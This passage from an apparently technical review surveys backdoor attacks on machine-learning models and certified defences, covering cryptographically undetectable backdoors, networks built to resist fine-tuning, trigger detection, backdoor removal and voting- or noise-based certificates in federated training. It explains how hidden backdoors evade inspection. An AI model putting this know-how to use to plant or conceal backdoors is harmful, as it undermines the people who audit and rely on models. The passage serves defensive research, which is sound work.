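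If the target inputs had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴³, nobody would submit one by chance, but an edge-case attack requires inputs that people do submit, even if only rarely. If one input in 1,000 is a target, a defender who samples about 4,600 inputs at random has a 99% chance of including at least one. The defender would still need correct labels and a way to tell a backdoor from an ordinary mistake. Proposition 2 is therefore more relevant to triggers that an attacker constructs than to rare natural inputs.

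### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives much stronger evidence that detection is hard. It considers a customer, such as a bank, that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

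The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs in the black-box version, but can also see every weight in the white-box version.

#### A backdoor based on digital signatures

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The attacker adds a signature check to an existing model. The check treats part of every input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer; otherwise it gives its usual answer.

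Someone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Forging a signature is hard as long as one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

This backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense. Someone who reads the weights might recognise the signature check, which is not hidden, but they still could not find an input that activates the backdoor.

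A network only a few layers deep can check signatures from some schemes, so a large federated model might have room for such a check. A client could then try to install the check by model replacement, but would have to fit it into the server's existing architecture. The paper does not study this attack.

#### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box construction uses a simple network with one hidden layer of cosines. It labels an input x by the sign of

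Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are random, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. The attacker departs from the training procedure only by choosing vectors gᵢ with a hidden pattern. Because of this pattern, adding a secret vector to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the total, which reverses the label.

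Telling these vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on such problems. A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which the paper describes as preliminary, relies on the difficulty of finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. These assumptions concern polynomial-time methods, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not contradict them, though a proof that P equals NP would.

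Anyone who sees an input both before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to get the cosine backdoor's secret vector, and then use it on any input. The signature backdoor does not have this weakness.

#### What this rules out

These backdoors make certifying a finished model seriously difficult. Suppose an honest training procedure always produces models with no adversarial examples, and an attacker uses an undetectable backdoor to produce models that look the same but have an adversarial example near every input. A certifier that approved every honest model and rejected every backdoored one would tell them apart, which no efficient method can do under the cryptographic assumptions.

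A certifier is sound if it never approves an unsafe model, and complete if it approves every safe one. The argument shows that no efficient certifier can be both for these training procedures. For white-box backdoors, an efficient sound certifier must even reject nearly all honest models, because it can't distinguish them from the backdoored models it always rejects. It therefore can't avoid the problem by leaving only a few difficult cases undecided.

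This argument does not apply to certificates for federated learning, because they use information about how the server trained the model. Under voting, the server knows that each client could affect only one group. Two models may therefore look identical even though only one was trained in a way that supports a certificate.

The attacker in the white-box construction also controls the random numbers, which hostile clients usually cannot do. The server normally chooses the starting parameters. In the cosine network, it could keep the vectors gᵢ fixed and accept only changes to the weights wᵢ. The paper suggests verifying the training procedure as a defence, but warns that this works only if the random numbers are trustworthy too. The customer could supply them, or several parties could generate them together so that they can be trusted if at least one party is honest.

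#### Can further training remove these backdoors?

The paper proves that further training can fail to remove an undetectable backdoor. An attacker can convert any network into another of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives exactly the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. The conversion stores the network's behaviour redundantly, so changing any single weight has no effect. Gradient descent therefore never changes the network.

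This would be a problem for a customer who briefly fine-tunes a model from a supplier. In federated learning it would be easier to notice, because every honest client would compute a gradient of zero and send back an unchanged model. The attacker would also need the server's architecture to have the extra layer. But the result shows that a defence based on continued training, like the clean training step that Fenaux and colleagues proposed, cannot work against every backdoor.

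### Recognising a trigger when it appears

A defender who cannot tell whether a model contains a backdoor may still be able to recognise an input that activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, studied this with a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
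2. Chance selects an input from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

Guessing succeeds half the time. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best success rate a defender can guarantee is about

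1 − cVε

or one half if that is larger. Here c is a constant and V is the class's VC dimension, as in the formula by Manoj and Blum. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/V.

#### How the defender wins

The defender takes a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. If the sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, there is at least an 80% chance that it misses every input where the backdoored function differs from the original. In that case, the prediction depends only on the original function's behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the received function's answer.

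In the proof, the defender's probability of failure is at most about 15Vε. If V is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, this bound is 0.15%. With the same V and a backdoor that affects one input in 1,000, the bound exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee.

The formula gives some support to the idea that high-capacity models are harder to defend. Suppose the class can give any labels to a set of V inputs, and the attacker chooses an original function that labels them at random. Changing one label gives a function that looks just as random, so the defender cannot tell which label changed. The backdoor affects 1/V of the inputs, the share at which the guarantee starts to fail.

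Large networks can have a VC dimension, V, in the millions. If V is 10 million, the guarantee is useful only for backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 10 million. However, V is a worst-case measure of the whole class of networks. Trained networks usually learn real patterns instead of random labels, so their answers may be much easier to predict.

#### Limits on the defender's computing power

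The method above can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders limited to polynomial time, and proved that these can defend any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. They can also defend some classes that can't be learned efficiently. For small decision trees with inputs drawn uniformly at random, for example, the defender can check an input in about the time it takes to run the tree once.

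But they also proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker uses a form of obfuscation that rewrites a program so that the backdoor can't be found efficiently. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so the limit applies to them as a general class. The proof does not show that networks produced by ordinary training are equally hard to defend.

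#### Why the trigger is random

The guarantee requires the trigger to be chosen at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. Otherwise defence can be impossible even when V is only 1. Christiano and colleagues consider functions that equal 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, it could choose an original function that equals 1 there and a backdoored function that equals 1 somewhere else. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would receive a function with its 1 in a random place and an input labelled 0, so it could only guess which case it faced.

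The positive result does not cover an edge-case attacker, because that attacker chooses its target inputs. The defender also sees only a finished function and one input, whereas a federated server has more information, such as which groups of clients trained which models.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues adapt a technique from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. The user runs the program on several random inputs whose outputs can be combined to give the answer they need, rather than computing that answer directly with the program.

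For example, suppose the correct output is 3x, and an attacker has changed a model's answer at x = 10 from 30 to 0. The defender picks a random number, say 4, and asks the model about 14 and 4. If both answers are correct, they are 42 and 12, and the difference is 30. The defender never asks about 10, and the attacker cannot predict which inputs the defender will use instead. Repeating this with different random numbers reduces the risk that a wrong answer affects the result.

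The defender has to query the model on inputs that look ordinary, because a model may be unreliable on unusual ones even without an attack. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible for certain kinds of data. Randomised smoothing queries the model on inputs close to the target, which an attacker can corrupt together. Their method can succeed where smoothing fails because it uses inputs drawn from the whole distribution.

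#### What they guarantee

Their definition of security resembles a federated certificate. Whether or not the original model contained a backdoor, the defender's output must be essentially the same as that of a clean model produced independently of the original. The output can still contain ordinary mistakes. The guarantee limits the effect of an attack and doesn't require knowing whether one occurred.

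Some of Goldwasser and colleagues' methods produce a whole clean model, while others only correct the answer for one input at a time, which can take much less computation. They all treat the original model as a black box, so its size and the way the attacker hid the backdoor do not matter. A defender could always train a new model instead, so the methods are required to use fewer resources than that would.

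The main limitation is that the correct labels must follow a suitable pattern. The proofs cover labels close to a linear function or a polynomial, and yes-or-no labels close to a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Labels for photographs or next words in a sentence may not follow any of these patterns. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, and describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

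Their assumptions about the attacker are almost the reverse of those in the game by Christiano and colleagues, where the attacker chooses the distribution and the target input is drawn at random. Here, the attacker can choose the target but has no control over the distribution, which occurs naturally. This is closer to an edge-case attack, where the attacker chooses a rare input but cannot change what people's photographs look like.

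Removal differs from prevention, which has to work during training. A server that can remove backdoors could let one into the shared model and still give users safe answers. A good aggregation rule may prevent backdoors but leave the server unable to repair a model that somebody else trained. Manoj and Blum's learner instead detects poison before the model is in use.

### What an impossibility theorem would have to show

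To rule out useful federated certificates, a theorem would have to assume the same attacker as those certificates, with k hostile clients out of n that can send anything. It would also have to cover everything the server might do during training, such as dividing clients into groups or adding noise. The proofs about finished models do not cover these choices.

The theorem would also need to require a minimum accuracy, because otherwise a server could certify every prediction by ignoring its clients. It would have to allow the server to leave some predictions uncertified, then show that any sufficiently accurate method must leave most predictions uncertified.

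Computational hardness is unlikely to be enough for such a proof, because counting votes is easy. The proof would probably have to show that the server lacks the necessary information, as Karimireddy and colleagues did when they proved that a server cannot always tell an unusual honest client from a hostile one.

A simple version of this argument works for some rare inputs. Suppose only three clients have photographs of a certain airline's planes, and the server's method learns whichever label those clients give them. The model learns "plane" if the three clients are honest, but "truck" if they are hostile and label the same photographs "truck". The prediction therefore cannot have a certificate against three hostile clients, regardless of the network's size or the server's computing power.

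This rules out certificates only for predictions that depend on very few clients. It does not apply to an ordinary plane that thousands of clients could teach the model to recognise. To support Wang and colleagues' claim about high-capacity models, a theorem would also have to show that large models can be accurate only if many of their predictions depend on a few clients, and that this is not true of smaller models.

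## Which backdoors can be certified?

The hardness results do not rule out certificates against attackers whose changes are limited. A certificate against a trigger attack may assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples, the size of the trigger, or both. Most certification methods come from centralised training, where the defender holds every training example and can add noise to it or choose which model learns from it.

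The certificates also differ in what they compare. The weaker kind proves that the poisoned model gives the triggered input the same label as a model trained on clean data would. This certificate still holds if the trigger alone fools the clean model, as an adversarial example does, even though the label is then wrong. The stronger kind proves that the poisoned model gives the triggered input the label that a clean model would give the original input.

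### Adding noise to the training data

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, treated training and prediction as one function of the training pixels, the training labels and the pixels of the test image. They changed each of these values at random with a probability of 10%, trained a network on the result, and repeated this 10,000 times. They then took a vote among the networks' predictions. An attack that changes only a few values is hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can shift the vote only slightly.

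Wang, Cao and colleagues tested the method on handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, with 100 training images and only black and white pixels. It certified 36% of test images against any two changes in total, but even the smallest backdoor with a trigger and a false label needs three: one pixel and one label in a training image, and one pixel in the test image. They concluded that the approach was feasible in theory but had limited effectiveness.

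Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, used Gaussian noise instead. They trained up to 1,000 models, each on a differently blurred copy of the training images, and took a vote. If the leading label has a share a of the votes, the runner-up has a share b, and the attacker adds the same trigger to r training images, the prediction is safe when the trigger is shorter than

σ(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)) / (2√r)

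This is the randomised smoothing formula divided by √r. With σ = 0.2 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certificate covers a trigger of length 0.26 in one training image, or of length 0.1 in six. For comparison, turning one black pixel white in a greyscale image is a change of length 1.

All triggers in the main experiments had length 0.1. Weber and colleagues counted only triggered inputs that had fooled an undefended model. Of these, RAB certified 23 to 24% on MNIST, about 24% on CIFAR-10, and 9 to 16% on ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs. The models started from pretrained weights and then learned from only 0.1% of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training data (60 and 50 images, respectively).

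RAB's proof covers changes to the training images but not to their labels. It compares the attacked model with one trained on the same images and the attacker's false labels, but without the triggers. An edge-case backdoor has no trigger and works entirely through false labels, so the two models are the same and the certificate, though true, gives no protection against the backdoor.

### Dividing the data and voting

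*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote among the models. A hash function, which computes a number from an example's contents, assigns each example to a part, so adding or removing an example affects only one part and at most one vote. As with groups of clients, a prediction can therefore withstand a number of changes equal to about half its lead in votes. Altering an example or its label counts as two changes, because the altered version may join a different part.

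The last column of the table gives the number of additions or removals that at least half of the test images can withstand. The traffic sign images come from a German dataset with 43 classes.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per class in each part | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 5 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 2 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
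| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 100 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 18 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 9 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

Using more parts helps the vote on MNIST, where the models remain good enough, but on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs the models get so much worse that the certificates shrink.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) modified the method to let the models' training sets overlap in a structured way. This raised the share of certified inputs by up to 3.05% on MNIST, 3.87% on CIFAR-10 and 4.77% on the traffic signs, with the same accuracy on clean data.

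Harder tasks allow the training data to be split into very few parts. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) applied the original method to small versions of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with one model to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16. Even a unanimous vote among 16 models can withstand at most eight changes. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many parts a task allows by dividing the number of examples in the dataset by the number a model needs to learn the task.

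Voting can help against attacks too large for its certificate. When Wang and Feizi added a black patch to 32 training images, the backdoor worked on 70% of test images with a single model but only 23% when 16 models voted, each trained on a separate part of the data. This is probably because each model saw only about two of the poisoned images. With 128 poisoned images, the figures were 95% and 84%, so the protection shrinks as the attack grows.

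They also reduced the computation by making each model narrower as the number of parts grew. Training all 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model. Prediction was still slower, taking 119 seconds for 50,000 images compared with 15 seconds for the single model.

### Covering both the poisoned data and the trigger

Voting gives only the weaker kind of guarantee for triggered inputs, because the trigger may cause errors even in models trained without any poison. Several methods address this by also limiting the trigger's effect at test time.

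#### Random samples with noise

In *BagFlip*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni trained each model on a small random sample of the data so that few poisoned examples would reach it. They also randomly changed some features in both the sample and the test input to hide the trigger. BagFlip gives the stronger guarantee, which covers triggers that alter a limited number of features.

BagFlip did much better than the earlier noise methods on simple tasks. On MNIST images of 0s and 1s, with a trigger that changes one pixel, it certified 91.9% of test images with 3% of the training data poisoned, while RAB certified none with 1.5% poisoned. On two classes from CIFAR-10, BagFlip certified 29.2% of test images with 0.2% poisoned. But on all ten classes its certified radius was almost zero, because the models could not tolerate enough noise.

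#### Checking every model for triggers

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, replaced the noise with a direct check. They divided the data as in deep partition aggregation and then used a verification program on each model. For a given test input, the program tries to prove that no trigger within the stated limit would change that model's answer. If it cannot, the model abstains. The number of added or removed training examples that the prediction can withstand is

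⌊(A − B − C − t)/2⌋

where A and B are the numbers of verified votes for the winner and the runner-up, C is the number of abstentions, and t handles ties as before. An abstaining model counts as if it had voted for the runner-up. For example, suppose that out of 50 models, 38 give verified votes for "plane", 4 give verified votes for "truck", and 8 abstain. If "plane" wins ties, the prediction can withstand 13 changes together with any permitted trigger.

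Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on EMBER, a dataset of 600,000 software files for training malware detectors. The attacker altered 0.1% of these files and disguised malware at test time by changing three of its 2,351 features. An undefended network misclassified 66.4% of the disguised malware. The table shows the results for three certified methods, as percentages of the disguised malware.

| Method | Certified but wrong | Certified and correct | Not certified |
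|---|---|---|---|
| Voting alone | 24.9 | 19.6 | 55.5 |
| Trigger check alone | 6.6 | 29.1 | 64.4 |
| PECAN | 1.2 | 21.4 | 77.4 |

The 24.9% for voting alone is consistent with the proof. The amount of poison was within the certified limit, so models trained on clean files would also have misclassified this malware. Here the trigger worked as an adversarial example, which voting is not designed to stop.

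PECAN avoids nearly all these errors but leaves more than three quarters of the malware undecided. If the defender instead accepts the majority label without a certificate, 25.5% of the malware gets through.

PECAN also works only with simple networks so far. The experiments used fully connected networks with four layers, because the verification program abstains more often on deeper ones. A more exact program took 42 minutes to check one image on 100 convolutional networks. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained at most 100 models, and 100 models can withstand no more than 25 altered images, or 0.05% of the training set.

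#### The 2026 certificate

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines different defences in one proof. It measures how well anyone could distinguish a clean run from an attacked one at each stage, then combines these measurements numerically. The defender can use private training or voting against the poison, and Gaussian noise on the test input against the trigger. This gives the stronger kind of guarantee without verifying each network.

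For voting with two possible labels, the theorem reduces to a short formula. Let N be the number of models, R the number of poisoned examples and q = 1 − R/N the share of models that the attacker cannot reach. Let a be the winner's share of the votes across all models and noisy copies of the input. A trigger of length L cannot change the label if

q Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − a)/q) − L/σ) > ½

With 100 models and a vote of 90% to 10%, the formula gives these limits:

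| Poisoned examples | Longest trigger covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28σ |
| 10 | 1.08σ |
| 20 | 0.83σ |
| 30 | 0.50σ |
| 40 | None |

The certificate therefore lets a defender trade protection against poison for protection against triggers. Covering a trigger that turns one black pixel white, together with ten poisoned examples, would require a σ of at least 0.93. The models would then have to classify very noisy images and still agree 90% of the time.

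For private training, the paper proves tighter bounds by treating additions and removals separately. Ten changes could be ten additions, nine additions and one removal, and so on. Checking each of these 11 cases gives a larger certificate than using a single bound for all of them. The defender still has to train many models to estimate the vote.

The paper also corrects a mistake in an earlier certificate by Liu and colleagues. Their proof assumed that changing r training examples could shift the sum of the gradients no further than changing one example, but the shift can be r times as large. Their certificate therefore covered less than it appeared to.

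The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. The certificate does not cover attacks on this pretraining. If an attacker had poisoned ImageNet or tampered with the pretrained network, every model in the vote could have the same backdoor.

### Which attacks the certificates cover

The table sets these results beside the federated certificates. "Half the lead" means half the winner's lead in the vote.

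| Attack | Certificate that applies | Largest attack covered | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trigger, few poisoned examples | BagFlip, PECAN or the 2026 certificate, in centralised training | One pixel and 3% poison on two MNIST digits; with PECAN, at most 0.05% poison on CIFAR-10 | Noise lowers accuracy, and large networks are hard to verify |
| Large or semantic trigger | Voting | Any trigger, with poisoned examples or hostile clients up to half the lead | An added trigger may fool clean models by itself |
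| Edge-case inputs, few hostile clients | Voting among groups of clients | Hostile clients up to half the lead | Honest models may disagree or share the wrong answer |
| Model poisoning with updates of any size | Voting among groups, or client-level differential privacy | With voting, 100 of 1,000 clients for 74 to 81% of MNIST images; with privacy, about 4 of 200 on two digits | Many groups or much noise are needed, and CRFL does not apply |
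| Hostile majority | None | None | The honest clients' data no longer determine the answer |

The methods in this table restrict the attack. Manoj and Blum's impossibility result for classifiers with zero memorisation capacity restricts the model instead.

A semantic trigger in an unmodified photograph, such as a striped wall behind a car, is easier to certify than a large patch added afterwards. Because the submitted photograph is the original, the weaker guarantee is as good as the stronger one. This doesn't hold for an added patch, because even a clean model may misclassify the patched photograph.

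No method that learns from its clients can always certify its predictions against half of them being hostile. Suppose all 1,000 clients label certain photographs "plane" in one training run and "truck" in another, and the method learns whichever label they use. A third run, in which 500 clients use each label, differs from each of the first two by 500 clients. The prediction in the third run can match the prediction in only one of the first two, so a certificate against 500 hostile clients must be false for the other.

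### Rare inputs

An edge-case input is unmodified, so voting applies to it directly. The difficulty is getting enough honest models to agree.

For example, if 1,000 clients are split into 50 groups of 20, with one model per group, a rare photograph of a plane might get 27 votes for "plane", 22 for "truck" and one for something else. That lead of five votes withstands two hostile clients, or 0.2% of the total. The edge-case attacks in *Attack of the Tails* used 0.5 to 1% of clients, which would be 5 to 10 here. Withstanding five would require a vote such as 30 to 20, and withstanding ten would require one such as 35 to 15.

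#### How the number of groups affects the vote

A vote of 27 to 22 could arise if only 30 of the 1,000 clients held photographs of this kind of plane. With random grouping, about 23 of the 50 groups would include at least one of these clients. Suppose one such client is enough for its group's model to learn the right label, so 23 models vote "plane". If 4 of the other 27 models also vote "plane" and 22 vote "truck", the result is 27 to 22.

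The next table changes the number of groups but keeps these assumptions. "Plane" wins any tie.

| Groups | Groups with a relevant client | Votes for "plane" | Votes for "truck" | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 groups of 10 | 26 | 37 | 60 | "Truck", against 11 hostile clients |
| 50 groups of 20 | 23 | 27 | 22 | "Plane", against 2 |
| 25 groups of 40 | 18 | 19 | 6 | "Plane", against 6 |
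| 10 groups of 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | "Plane", against 5 |

With 100 groups, the server would certify the wrong label, and with more confidence than it could certify the right label in any other row. This would happen without an attacker, because most groups have no such plane in their training data. A server that chooses the number of groups to get the largest certificates on ordinary inputs could therefore do worse on rare ones.

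The figures for larger groups are probably too optimistic. In a group of 40, one client contributes only a fortieth of the average, so its photographs may not be enough to teach the model.

The server could also spread the relevant clients more evenly. If it put all 30 in different groups, 30 of the 50 models would learn the right label. If the other 20 voted in the same proportions as before, the vote would be 33 to 16, enough to withstand eight hostile clients. The clustering in CARVY-FL aims for this kind of mix, but it might not detect a small difference such as a few unusual planes.

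#### What the measurements suggest

Certified accuracy is usually averaged over the test set, so it can hide failures on rare inputs. If rare inputs make up 1% of the test set, zero certified accuracy on them lowers the average by at most one percentage point.

When Levine and Feizi increased the number of parts from 50 to 100 in the traffic-sign experiment, the average number of images per class in each part fell from about 18 to 9. The accuracy of a single model fell by more than half, and the number of changes that half the test images could withstand fell from 20 to 4. This is some indirect evidence that rare inputs within a class could suffer a similar fall, even if the class has plenty of examples overall.

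In the same paper, Levine and Feizi got more encouraging results when the attacker could change labels but not images. All the models can then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and each needs only its own part's labels to learn the classes. With 100 parts, single-model accuracy on the traffic signs was 95.0% instead of 35.6%. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, each model had only about five labelled images per class, but the vote was 89.0% accurate, and its predictions for half the test images could withstand 392 false labels.

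A federated server could get a similar benefit by taking a network pretrained on public images, keeping its feature layers fixed, and letting each group train only the last layer. The voting proof would still cover anything the clients sent, including new images, because the clients could not change the shared features. It would not cover a backdoor already in the public network. The method would help only if the shared features distinguished the rare planes from trucks.

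To measure the benefit for rare inputs, researchers should certify predictions on a separate test set of such inputs and vary how many honest clients hold similar examples. They should report how many predictions are certified with the right label and how many with the wrong one.

### Moving the methods to federated training

In federated learning, the server cannot hash the examples because it never receives them. If each client divided its own data among all the models, a hostile client could ignore the rule and corrupt every model. The server therefore has to divide the clients into groups, and it loses control over the mix of data in each group.

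Adding noise to the training examples transfers less well to federated training. The proofs for RAB and BagFlip require noise on the poisoned examples too, and a hostile client can leave it out. The server can add noise to the model or to the combined update, as CRFL and client-level differential privacy do, but this requires a different proof.

Defences against triggers at test time transfer more easily, because they apply after training. A server could divide its clients into groups, train one model per group, and run PECAN's check on every model. The same formula would give the number of hostile clients that a prediction could withstand when the test input also contains a small trigger. Adding Gaussian noise to the test input would work similarly with the 2026 certificate. In both cases the certificate would cover model poisoning, because the proof already treats any group with a hostile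 client as compromised.

The tighter privacy calculation should also transfer, because client-level private training treats each client's update as the centralised version treats a single example's gradient.

Systems like Google's newer one, where phones upload encrypted data, could use more of the centralised methods. The training program could divide the data or add noise without showing the examples to the operator. A hostile phone could still upload many false examples, so the program should keep each phone's data in a single part to prevent one phone from affecting every model.

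### Results that would extend the guarantees

Better ways of counting votes may add little. Wang and Feizi describe a conjecture that voting is already close to the best possible defence against poisoned data if each model learns from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is correct, larger certificates will have to come mainly from models that need less data. For edge-case backdoors, the most useful result would be a training method that reliably learns a rare kind of input from one or two clients' examples without letting those clients affect other groups.

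Certifying against triggers mainly requires a faster way to verify large networks. Checking 100 models per prediction is too slow for most uses if each image takes 42 minutes. Sharing calculations between similar models could help, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Even then, the defender has to state in advance what changes a trigger may make. A limit of three altered features makes sense for some malware, but sunglasses on a face change many pixels. To certify against sunglasses, the defender would need to define precisely which photographs count as the same face with sunglasses, and have a way to check a model on all of those photographs.
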